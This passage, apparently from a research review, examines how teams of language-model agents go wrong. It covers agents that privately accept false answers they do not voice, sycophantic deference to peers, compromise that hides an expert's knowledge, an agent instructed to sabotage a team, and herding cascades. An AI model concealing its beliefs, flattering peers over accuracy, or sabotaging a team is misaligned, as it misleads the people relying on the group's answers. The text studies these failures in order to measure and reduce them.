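Agents can also accept an answer without showing it in the transcript. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, set up discussions among ten agents, three of which were told to promote the same false answer to a factual question. After each of 16 rounds, the researchers questioned the other seven privately. On average across six models, these seven gave the false answer in private after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it in the discussion in only 19.7%. In one discussion about a painter's birthplace, an agent that had already named the wrong city in private only asked the others why sources disagreed.

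In the private question, Huang and colleagues told agents to use both their knowledge and the discussion, so the agents might just have been reporting what the group had said. The researchers therefore asked again for each agent's own view, and 86.4% of the false answers stayed the same. Part of the gap between public and private answers comes from the format, because agents in an open discussion don't have to state an answer. The AI judge that labelled their messages may also have missed implied endorsements. The gap should be smaller in a standard debate, where every agent must give an answer in each round.

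Huang and colleagues recommend recording a private answer from every agent in each round. This would reveal silent agreement and dissent, but not what an agent would have answered without its peers. Measuring that also requires asking some agents to reconsider alone.

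## Sycophancy between agents and consensus by compromise

An agent can give way to a single peer, even without a majority against it. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's task. Conformity is broader and includes cases that aren't sycophantic, such as an agent changing its answer, perhaps sensibly, because four peers disagree with it and it decides they are probably right.

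The usual sign of sycophancy is agreement without new evidence. Suppose one agent answers Canberra and explains why, its only peer answers Sydney without giving a reason, and the first agent then thanks the peer and switches to Sydney. This switch suggests sycophancy but doesn't prove it, because an agent that trusted its peer more than itself might write the same reply.

A model can abandon a correct answer under pressure from one insistent speaker or an announced consensus. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on humanities questions that it answered correctly and confidently when alone. The model gave up the right answer 44% of the time when a user insisted on a wrong one, and 36% of the time when it read three unattributed arguments for the wrong answer. The latter rate rose to 81% when a closing line added that all three perspectives agreed. The insistent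 speaker in this test was a user, not another agent.

### Measuring disagreement collapse

Yao and colleagues base their measures on cases of *positive disagreement*, where the agents disagree and at least one is right. The *disagreement collapse rate* is the share of positive disagreements in round 0 that do not end with every agent right. The *negative agreement rate* is meant to capture how often an agent abandons a right position. Its formula gives the share of positive disagreements followed by a round in which no agent is right.

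In this invented example, two agents answer five questions, and the right answer is always A.

| Question | Round 0 | Round 1 | Collapse? | Right answer lost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | A, A | No | No |
| 2 | A, C | C, C | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | A, B | A, B | Yes | No |
| 4 | D, A | D, D | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | B, C | B, B | Not counted | Not counted |

Question 5 doesn't count because no agent was right at the start. The collapse rate is 3/4 (75%), and the negative agreement rate is 2/4 (50%).

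Neither number measures sycophancy. Nobody gave in on question 3, yet it counts as a collapse, and two agents that never changed their answers would have a collapse rate of 100%. On question 1, the second agent may have agreed only to be agreeable, and both measures count that as a success. Yao and colleagues therefore added a *sycophancy score*. GPT-5-mini reads the discussion and rates from 0 to 100 how much an agent echoes its peers instead of reasoning for itself.

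The debates used Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B and ran for five rounds. In some, a Qwen judge had to pick one debater's answer. The table gives percentages for CommonsenseQA.

| Team | Best single model | Debate | Collapse rate | Debate with judge | Collapse rate with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwens | 85.5 | 83.6 | 81.7 | 86.7 | 41.3 |
| Two Llamas | 85.0 | 83.7 | 86.4 | 85.3 | 41.2 |
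| One of each | 85.5 | 81.0 | 80.4 | 86.5 | 35.5 |
| Three Qwens | 85.5 | 85.6 | 43.4 | 86.1 | 50.0 |
| Two Qwens, one Llama | 85.5 | 85.9 | 43.3 | 86.7 | 59.1 |

The rates above 80% are harder to interpret because they include stalemates, which cannot happen when a judge decides. When two debaters disagree and one is right, choosing between their first answers at random would fail half the time. The judges failed 36% to 41% of the time. Without a judge, teams of three have lower failure rates than pairs, partly because two of the three may be right from the start.

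On MMLU-Pro, three Qwen agents scored 72.1% after debating, compared with 66.5% for one agent. Voting without debate might have produced the same improvement.

Across the CommonsenseQA experiments, agents with higher sycophancy scores also had higher negative agreement rates, with a correlation of 0.90. Yao and colleagues conclude that agents abandon right answers through superficial agreement. However, GPT-5-mini was instructed to look for agents that changed their responses to match others. An agent that swapped a right answer for a peer's wrong one would therefore tend to score high on both measures, so the correlation is weak evidence about why agents switched. Sycophancy scores were lowest in the first round and rose later, so Yao and colleagues recommend stopping after two or three exchanges.

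### Peacemakers and troublemakers

Yao and colleagues also varied how agreeable the agents were, using eight levels of instruction. These ranged from a "peacemaker", which had to please the other agents even when that conflicted with the facts, to a "troublemaker", which had to put accuracy and honesty first even if that meant disagreeing. The name "troublemaker" is misleading, since nobody told these agents to start arguments.

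For two Qwens on CommonsenseQA, accuracy ranged from 82.0% to 83.9% over 45 combinations of levels, and it was lowest when both were peacemakers. With no such instructions, they scored 83.6%. For one Qwen and one Llama, accuracy ranged from 79.0% to 82.1% over 81 combinations, compared with 81.0% without the instructions. The largest difference between the best and worst combinations was 5.9 points, for the mixed pair on MMLU-Pro.

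The paper recommends mixing peacemakers and troublemakers, but the evidence for this is weak. The researchers picked the best of dozens of combinations on the same questions they used to score them, and the gains over the default were about a quarter of a point and one point. On CommonsenseQA, one pair did best when both agents were troublemakers, which contradicts the advice. The evidence that two peacemakers do badly is stronger, but this is unsurprising because they are instructed to sacrifice accuracy. Changing the judge's sycophancy level made little difference.

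The most stubborn team may not always be the best. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports that instructions which made models resist wrong peers also made them reject right ones. The instructions could change how much a model favoured its own answer, but could not make it do so only when that answer was right.

### When stronger models outnumber weaker ones

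Adding better models does not reliably protect a team. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) ran debates among three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, listed here from most to least able. Each task used five samples of 100 questions, and each debate had two exchanges. The table compares the accuracy of the majority vote before and after debate.

| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
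|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llamas | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| Three Llamas | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Two Llamas, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |

Accuracy fell in 21 of 30 comparisons across the ten teams, including every comparison on CommonsenseQA. The losses for the team of two GPT-4o-minis and one Mistral are small enough that they could be chance. The team of two Llamas and one Mistral lost 7 to 8 points on every task, which is much less likely to be chance. But a team of three Llamas, with no weaker member, lost about half as much, so the Mistral agent cannot explain the mixed team's whole decline.

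Agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no peer shared it, and those that kept a right answer through the first exchange were more likely to abandon it in the second. Wynn and colleagues did not ask agents to reconsider alone, so some of these changes might have happened even without peers.

To test whether sycophancy was the cause, Wynn and colleagues told the agents that they would receive a payoff only for correct answers. Corruptions did not fall significantly and in many cases rose. If the agents had been agreeing in order to please, the payoff should have made them more independent, provided it influenced them at all. Agents that treat their peers' answers as probably right would follow them with or without a payoff, much as Deutsch and Gerard's subjects conformed more when accuracy could win them a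 prize. The result therefore fits mistaken trust at least as well as sycophancy. Wynn and colleagues conclude that sycophancy alone cannot explain the failures.

### Compromise with an expert

On a multiple-choice question, an agent can only keep its answer or change it. Rankings, estimates and plans also allow a compromise, in which every agent concedes something and no agent's original view is adopted in full. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) studied such compromise in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, using teams of four agents that answered alone, talked freely for four rounds and then voted.

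In one task, the team ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. One agent had received expert information about every item. It once declined to move a portable heater up the list because the spacesuits already controlled temperature. Another agent acknowledged the point but proposed eighth place as a compromise.

Averaging explains why compromise can make a team less accurate than its expert. Suppose an item belongs in 13th place, and the expert puts it there while three others put it 5th. The average position is 7th, six places off. The members' average error is also six places, so a team that compromises can do as well as its average member and still do worse than its expert. Pappu and colleagues found this pattern, with teams matching or beating their average member but not the expert.

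The next table gives the total ranking error for teams built from Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, where lower is better. Lost at Sea is a similar survival task. In Student Body President, a hidden-profile task, the team ranks four candidates.

| Task | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | 14.8 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
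| Lost at Sea | 20.0 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student Body President | 2.5 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Pappu and colleagues split the team's shortfall in two. The *identification gap* is how much the team improves when it learns who the expert is. The *leveraging gap* is how far the team still falls short of the expert once it knows. On Lost at Sea, these gaps were 31.8 − 30.6 = 1.2 and 30.6 − 20.0 = 10.6, so not knowing who the expert was explained little of the shortfall. Naming the expert did not help on the moon task, but on Student Body President it closed over 40% of the shortfall.

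The agents failed to use the expert even though the prompt told everyone to adopt the expert's complete ranking, change it only for clear reasons and avoid averaging. Four experts did about as well as one, so discussion itself was not the problem. Automatic tuning of the moon prompt reduced the error from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert, but the tuned prompt essentially told the other agents to copy the expert's ranking.

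In the moon and student tasks, teams whose transcripts contained more proposals to compromise had larger shortfalls (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69), as did teams whose expert made more concessions. Teams that deferred more to the expert had smaller shortfalls. The Lost at Sea results were in the same direction but were not significant. These correlations support the explanation but don't prove it, because teams whose first rankings were further apart may have both compromised more and done worse.

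### Expertise on ordinary benchmarks

The paper's best-known figure comes from different experiments, in which teams of more capable models answered 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The abstract reports losses of up to 41.1% relative to the expert, "even when explicitly told who the expert is". The results do not support that description. The 41.1% comes from a team that did not know who the expert was, and the comparison is not with any actual member. It is with the share of questions that at least one member could answer:

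$$\text{relative gap} = \frac{\text{at least one member right} - \text{team accuracy}}{\text{at least one member right}}$$

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the relative gap was (47.5 − 28.0)/47.5 = 41.1%. The smallest gap was 6.3%, on MMLU-Pro.

| Benchmark | Vote, no discussion | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Best single model | At least one member right |
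|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 73.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 44.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 29.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

With the expert named, the gaps shrink to between 3.7% and 24.2%, and teams beat their best single model on four of the five benchmarks. That is not a fair test either, because the researchers chose the expert for each question using the answer key, which no team could have in real use. In the SimpleQA prompt, they even stated that the expert's first answer was known to be correct.

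The fairest comparison is between the best single model and a team that does not know which member is its expert. These teams came within two points of the best model on four benchmarks and fell 10.5 points short on MATH-500. They beat a vote without discussion on all five. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 alone scored 29.0% and its three teammates scored 12.5% to 15.0%, yet the team scored 28.0%, twice the vote's score. The teams evidently made some use of their strongest member.

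On GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500, naming the expert in the prompt, without telling the team to defer, raised accuracy by 7 and 12 points respectively. Failure to identify the expert therefore accounted for more than half of the shortfall on both benchmarks. Pappu and colleagues' conclusion that teams mainly fail to use known expertise holds for the survival tasks, but not in general.

### Larger teams and saboteurs

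In the ranking tasks, Pappu and colleagues compared teams of two, four and eight agents, with one expert in each team. Larger teams fell further behind their expert, with correlations between team size and shortfall of 0.32 to 0.59. But every added member was a non-expert, so the expert went from half of the team to an eighth of it. The experiment shows that adding non-experts dilutes expertise, but it doesn't test whether larger teams do worse when the number of experts grows with team size.

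Compromise may also protect a team from sabotage. In another experiment, no agent had expert information, and one received the worst possible ranking and instructions to sabotage the team. Performance barely fell. Pappu and colleagues suggest that compromise weakens a saboteur's influence as well as an expert's. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the final vote would also have limited the damage and there were only three runs per condition. If it is right, training agents to defer to anyone presented as an expert could make a team easier to sabotage.

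### Does training on human approval cause this?

Many researchers blame reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains to score well with it. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) calls sycophantic behaviour "largely an artifact of RLHF". Pappu and colleagues are more careful, offering this kind of training as a possible cause of compromise that they did not establish. The argument needs five premises:

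1. People comparing answers tend to favour those that agree with the user.
2. The reward model learns to favour agreement as well.
3. Training against that reward makes the language model agree more often.
4. The habit extends from users to other agents.
5. This habit, and not something else, is what makes teams converge on errors or compromise with experts.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the best case for the first three. In the simplest version of their model, every answer that accepts a user's error earns reward $r_1$, every answer that corrects it earns $r_0$, and $\beta$ is the strength of training. Then

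$$\text{odds of agreeing after training} = \text{odds before} \times e^{\beta(r_1 - r_0)}$$

If a model agrees with an error 20% of the time and $\beta(r_1-r_0) = 1$, training raises the rate to about 40%. If the reward instead favours correction by the same amount, the rate falls to about 8%. A model that never agreed with the error would not start doing so, because this kind of training only makes existing behaviour more or less frequent.

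The researchers then used public reward models to score answers that agreed with a user's error and answers that corrected it. Agreeing answers earned the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Selecting high-reward answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the remaining majority.

Studies disagree about how much preference training contributes to sycophancy in full training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models at each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy towards users. Before preference training, the models were trained on example answers written by humans or models. After that earlier stage, they already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.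 Yet *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that preference training more than doubled sycophantic agreement in OLMo-3-7B, a model that Yang and colleagues also tested.

The choice of measure probably explains part of the conflict. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reports earlier work finding that, before this later training, models rarely gave up a right answer when merely challenged, but that they did afterwards. Following an opinion stated in the prompt is a different behaviour and seems to originate earlier. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that many of the components that carry a stated opinion in Llama-3.1-8B already existed in the base model, which has only learned to predict text. Later training more than doubled the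 effect of the ten strongest of these components and left the components that retrieve answers almost unchanged.

The evidence on peers is less favourable to the hypothesis. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared base and instruction-tuned models from four families, and the base models gave in to wrong peers at least as often in 10 of 12 comparisons. *Conformity in Large Language Models* had earlier found that instruction tuning reduced conformity to a unanimous wrong majority in all four models tested. If training on approval were the main reason models yield to peers, the base models should have yielded less.

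These comparisons do not rule out the hypothesis. A base model continues text, and after several lines that all choose B, another B is a likely continuation whether or not the model defers to anyone. Training could remove this copying and add a tendency to agree, with total conformity still falling. Instruction tuning also combines several stages, so the comparisons do not isolate the effect of human approval. The models had at most nine billion parameters and faced scripted peers, so the comparisons do not test compromise in an open discussion.

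Deference learned from users may carry over only partly to other agents for another reason. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that models deferred more to answers attributed to human experts than to those attributed to other language models.

Teams can also converge for reasons unrelated to sycophancy. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), agents that began with different evidence and positions often ended at the position their underlying model gave when asked directly. According to *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, reasoning tends to help agents working alone but can make a team less accurate, because reasoning agents tend to adopt answers they have seen and to share only the evidence for their own answers.

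A decisive experiment would take one model already trained to follow instructions and train three versions of it. The first would learn from ordinary human preferences, the second from the same preferences with a penalty for agreeing with users' errors, and the third only from whether its answers were correct. Shapira and colleagues derive a suitable penalty for the second version. The experiment would then expose teams built from each version, and from the starting model, to peers who are right, peers who are wrong and a named expert, with self-reflection as a control.

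If the hypothesis is correct, ordinary preference training will increase both unwarranted agreement with peers and compromise with experts, and the penalty will remove most of that increase without making agents ignore peers who are right. If the penalty reduced agreement with users but did not change how the teams behaved, the habit would not have carried over from users to peers. If the starting model already compromised just as much, the cause would lie earlier in training.

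## Herding and information cascades

When people answer in turn and see what earlier people chose, the group can settle on a wrong answer even if every member reasons well and nobody wants approval. Unlike the scripted majorities used in the tests, the majority in a real sequence forms from the members' own choices, so a chance lead among the first few can determine what everyone else answers.

Two papers independently explained herding in 1992. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) described an *informational cascade*, which begins when a person's choice no longer depends on their private information. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) reached a similar result with a different model. In both models, people copy others because earlier choices are real evidence.

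### The cascade model

The simplest version, from Bikhchandani and colleagues, works like this:

1. Either A or B is right, and both are equally likely at the start.
2. Each person gets a private signal, such as a hunch or a test result, that points to the right option with probability $p$. The signals err independently of one another.
3. People choose in a fixed order. Each sees all the earlier choices but not the signals behind them.
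4. Each person picks the option that is more likely to be right, given those choices and their own signal.

Suppose that $p = 2/3$, that A is right, and that people follow their own signal when the evidence is tied. The first person follows their signal. The second does too, because a signal that disagrees with the first choice produces a tie. The first two choices therefore reveal both people's signals.

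If the first two people both chose B, a third person whose signal favors A has two signals for B and one for A, and picks B. That choice reveals nothing about their signal, because they would have picked B with either one. The fourth person is then in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after. If the first two people disagreed, their choices cancel out and the third person relies on their own signal, as the first did. In general, private signals stop affecting choices once one option leads by two.

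To find how often the wrong option wins, take people two at a time. Both signals are right with probability 4/9 and both are wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise they cancel out and the next pair starts again. So

$$P(\text{wrong option locks in}) = \frac{(1-p)^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2} = \frac{1/9}{4/9 + 1/9} = \frac{1}{5}$$

On average, only 3.6 people reveal their signals before a cascade begins. Everyone after that is right 80% of the time, compared with 67% if they decided alone, but this accuracy doesn't improve as more people join. A vote among people who each follow only their own signal does become more accurate with size, from 79% with five voters to 83% with seven, 96% with 25 and more than 99.9% with 101.

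How often people settle on the wrong option depends on how they break ties. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, a person whose evidence is evenly split tosses a coin. The second person therefore sometimes copies the first by chance, and the third cannot tell whether that choice came from a signal or a coin toss. The wrong option then locks in two times in seven, so latecomers are right only 71% of the time. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), shows that under this rule people always get less than half the improvement that pooling all the signals would bring.

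The order of the signals matters as well. Everyone chooses A if the first four signals are A, A, B, B, but everyone chooses B if the same four arrive as B, B, A, A.

### Long queues with little evidence

Banerjee illustrates the same problem with two neighbouring restaurants. People initially believe that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being better. Of a hundred people, 99 have a signal that favours B, but the one whose signal favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second person's signal cancels out the first, leaving only the slight initial advantage, so the second person also chooses A. Everyone else does the same, although the hundred signals together make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed their own signal, the third would have learned from it and chosen B. Banerjee calls this harm to later people a *herd externality*.

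In Banerjee's formal model, people choose from a continuous range of options, only one of which gives any reward, and some people have no signal about which one it is. A herd can still form on a wrong option. There is also some chance that nobody finds the right option, however large the group, whereas somebody in a large enough group would find it if people chose without seeing each other's choices.

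A cascade provides no more evidence after a thousand people have joined than it did when it began. In the example with $p = 2/3$, members should be 80% sure that the shared choice is correct, based on the earlier choices alone, whether ten people agree or ten thousand. An outsider who treated each choice as independent would be almost certain of it.

This makes cascades easy to break. If a public announcement contradicts the cascade and is as reliable as one private signal, it reduces the lead from two to one, and the next person's own signal counts again. Conformity that comes from fear of disapproval should instead get harder to break as more people join. The same would happen with agents that mistake followers for independent witnesses, because each new follower would make them more confident.

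More information at the start can make a group worse off. Suppose the first person is right 68% of the time and everyone else 67%. The second person should defer to the first, and so should everyone after, so the group is right 68% of the time instead of the 80% it would reach if the first person were also right 67% of the time. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues note that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in inverse order of seniority, which kept the senior judges from swaying the rest.

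These results depend on people seeing choices but not reasons. If everyone could see all the earlier signals, the group would eventually settle on the right option. Reporting confidence would help too, because a person who moves from 80% to 67% confidence in B reveals a contrary signal that a bare choice of B would hide. Teams of language models could in principle avoid cascades by passing on evidence or probabilities.

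### Music Lab

The best-known human study of this kind of feedback is Music Lab, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes it and reanalyses its data. Participants could listen to and download 48 unfamiliar songs in an online music market. The study had two experiments, each with nine separate copies of the market, or "worlds". In eight worlds, participants saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. In the ninth they saw no counts, so its downloads measured each song's appeal without social influence.

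Visible download counts made songs' success more unequal and less predictable. Those that did well in one world could do poorly in another, even though all the worlds started with the same songs and no downloads. The effect was stronger in the second experiment, which listed songs in order of popularity, than in the first, which arranged them in a random grid.

Later work was more encouraging. Salganik and Watts reported in 2008 that appealing songs eventually recovered, and a 2022 reanalysis by van de Rijt found that popularity moved closer to appeal as choices accumulated. Hashemi and colleagues applied van de Rijt's test to each world by comparing the first half of its downloads with the second. The rank correlation between downloads and independent appeal rose in 15 of the 16 worlds with visible counts. Its average rose from 0.633 to 0.773 in the first experiment and from 0.575 to 0.660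 in the second.

In the strict cascade model, a group that settles on a wrong choice never corrects it without new information from outside. In Music Lab, however, participants could hear a song before downloading it. The download counts influenced their judgement but did not replace it, so even late choices still carried some information about the songs.

### The same experiment with language models

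Hashemi and colleagues built a version of Music Lab for 13 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-R1 and several small Gemma models. They used a music generator to make 48 new songs, so that no model could have met them in training, and showed the agents only titles and lyrics. Each population consisted of copies of one model, with different ages, countries and musical tastes in their prompts. Agents took turns, and each did the following:

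1. It read the 48 titles and picked four songs.
2. It read the lyrics of those four and decided whether to recommend each one.
3. Each recommendation added one to that song's count before the next agent began.

Every model had one independent world of 1,440 agents, who saw no counts. It also had eight worlds of 720 agents each with *weak influence*, where counts were visible but the order of the songs was random, and eight of the same size with *strong influence*, where the most recommended songs came first. There were 168,480 agents across all models. They never exchanged messages, so any influence had to come through the counts and the order.

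To measure how far a world departed from independent judgement, the researchers compared each song's share of recommendations there, $p_i$, with its share in the independent world, $q_i$:

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{48} p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It is zero when the shares are identical. Under weak influence, it was on average about nine times as high for the models as for people, and under strong influence it was about four times as high.

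Models varied widely around these averages. Models without step-by-step reasoning diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5 diverged about as far as people did, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far. Parallel worlds also ended up with different favourites. This unpredictability was more than twice as high for non-reasoning models as for people, but only slightly higher on average for reasoning models.

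The next table gives the correlation between the final shares and independent appeal, and between the shares among later agents and those among the first 30. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match.

| Population | Appeal, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Appeal, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
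| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Average, reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Average, other models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

A high correlation with the first 30 agents does not prove influence, since copies of one model have similar tastes and would choose similarly anyway. It is stronger evidence of influence when the correlation with appeal is low. Under strong influence, nearly 700 Gemma 3 4B agents reproduced the ranking that the first 30 happened to set, almost regardless of which songs the model preferred when it chose alone. This comes close to a cascade in the strict sense. GPT-5's choices still followed its independent preferences closely.

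The models corrected themselves much less reliably than people. The correlation with appeal rose from the first half of the recommendations to the second in some models and worlds and fell in others. Under strong influence, the average change was close to zero. Reasoning models herded less but did not reliably correct themselves either. A longer run might still have produced a correction.

It is hard to say whether reasoning itself protected the better models, because the reasoning models also scored much higher on a general capability index, averaging 32.0 compared with 11.4 for the others. Across the 13 models, those with higher scores tended to diverge less under strong influence (rank correlation of −0.85). GPT-5 nano, a weak reasoning model, was the only one of the five reasoning models that diverged further than some of the non-reasoning models under strong influence.

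The ninefold figure comes from a loose comparison with people. The models judged different songs, read lyrics instead of listening, recommended songs instead of downloading them, and had to pick exactly four. Under weak influence they saw a list, while people saw a grid. People also favoured songs near the top of a list far more than most of the models did, so some of the human herding under strong influence may have come from position alone. That would make the fourfold figure an underestimate. Hashemi and colleagues treat the human data as a rough benchmark and call for a matched experiment with people.

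Divergence is not the same as error here, because no song was the right answer. Picking popular songs is sensible when an agent sees only 48 titles. When agents could read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75. This suggests that the counts increased divergence partly by influencing which songs agents read at all. A team that reviews only the most popular proposals could have the same problem.

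### How networks shape influence

Agents need not see everyone's choices for a few of them to dominate. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, worked out how much independent information a population's final estimate contains. In their model, each agent starts with its own noisy estimate of a number and repeatedly averages it with the estimates of agents it reads. If $w_i$ is the weight of agent $i$'s first estimate in the final result, the effective sample size is

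$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

This differs from the effective number of voters for correlated errors. Here the errors are independent at the start, and information is lost because some agents have much more influence than others.

Suppose every agent attends most to the same agent, and that agent attends most to one other. Liu and colleagues prove that if attention is narrow enough, the effective sample size is at most 8, whether the population has twenty agents or a million. As attention narrows further, the bound falls to 2, because only the dominant pair still has influence.

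Wide attention is not always enough to solve the problem. If each agent gives equal weight to everyone it is connected to, and agent $i$ has $d_i$ connections, the effective sample size in the long run is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i d_i\right)^2}{\sum_i d_i^2}$$

When all agents have the same number of connections, this equals the size of the population. When one central agent is connected to 100 others that have no other connections, it is only about 4. This fits the earlier findings that a ring of agents did as well as a fully connected team and that a team with a merging agent at its centre did worse.

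Liu and colleagues controlled "attention" by choosing which peers' messages each agent saw; the term does not refer here to the mechanism inside a language model. In one test, each of 24 copies of Qwen2.5-7B held a different clue, and a confidently wrong agent sat at the centre of the network. Accuracy was 64 percentage points higher with wide attention than with narrow. Removing the wrong agent eliminated the collapse in accuracy, so narrow attention did harm by giving a bad source too much influence. A rule that reduced an agent's weight as more peers attended to it raised accuracy under narrow attention from 10% to 61% over the discussion.

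More connections between agents can also spread an error faster. According to Hashemi and colleagues, Han and colleagues (2026) found that teams of seven agents facing misinformation converged sooner in denser networks but were more likely to agree confidently on a wrong answer.

### Predicting a cascade from one agent

Experimenters may be able to predict a cascade because they can ask a language model the same question hundreds of times. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tried this with networks of 1,000 agents, all running the small open model Mistral 7B. Each agent decided whether to share a political post after reading how many of the accounts it followed had already shared it.

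The researchers first measured $f(m,k)$, the probability that a single agent shares a post when $m$ of its $k$ contacts have shared it. This probability depended on more than the proportion $m/k$. An agent with 2 sharing contacts out of 10 shared at most 1% of the time, while one with 20 out of 100 shared between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

An agent that declined could decide again whenever more of its contacts shared. If the count rises one at a time to $m$, the probability that the agent has shared by then is

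$$F(m,k) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} \bigl(1 - f(j,k)\bigr)$$

An agent with a 10% chance of sharing at each of five counts would have a 41% chance of eventually sharing. Small individual tendencies to share can therefore produce a large cascade.

With these measurements, Baumann and Starnini closely predicted the size of cascades in full simulations, including how many initial sharers were needed to set off a large one. When they averaged the response over agents with different numbers of contacts, the predictions failed. On networks with a few very well-connected agents, the predicted final proportion of sharers was off by 17 to 38 percentage points on average.

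The close match is partly a result of the experiment's design, since the agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers. The experiment also used a single model, one prompt (which told agents to maximise engagement) and four posts. An agent in a debate reads arguments and its own earlier answers, so its response would be much harder to measure. Even so, testing one agent against a majority of fixed size will not show how a whole network behaves.

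### Answering together or in turn

No cascade can start in a round where all agents answer before reading each other's answers, as in round 0 of the standard protocol. Each agent's initial answer is recorded, so a vote can use it whatever happens in later rounds. The remaining risk before any exchange is that agents make the same errors, which changing the order in which they answer cannot remove.

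Later rounds are more vulnerable to cascades, even if all agents update at once. Baumann and Starnini's agents decided simultaneously within each round, and cascades still spread from one round to the next. Each extra round gives an agent another chance to conform, and its peers then treat its new answer as evidence.

When agents answer in turn, as in a group chat or a chain of reviewers, the first answers have more influence. An agent that copies the others also leaves no record of the answer it would have given alone, so that information can be permanently lost. But working in sequence helps when later agents can check or extend earlier work, and it takes less computation if the team can stop early.

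Both 1992 papers suggest a compromise in which the first few people choose without seeing one another's choices. In the example with $p = 2/3$ and ties going to a person's own signal, if the first five people choose this way and everyone else then chooses in turn, the later people are right 86% of the time, compared with 80% when everyone chooses in turn from the start. If the first 25 choose this way, the figure is 97%. In the cascade model, it is also better for the best-informed member to go last, because a strong signal can then break a wrong cascade. A team whose strongest model speaks first risks getting little more than that model's answer.

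## Hidden profiles: knowledge that groups fail to pool

Answering separately protects a team from cascades, but it works only if the members know enough to find the right answer alone. In a *hidden profile* they don't, because the facts that every member has point to a wrong option, while each member also holds private facts that point to the right one when the group combines them. To solve the task, the members have to talk before they agree.

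### Three members, two candidates

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) describes a group of three that must choose between candidates A and B. Seven facts favour A, four favour B, and all eleven are equally important. Every member knows all four facts for B but only three for A.

| Member | Facts for A | Facts for B | Better candidate on these facts |
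|---|---|---|---|
| X | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| Y | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| Z | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| All three together | a1 to a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | A, by 7 to 4 |

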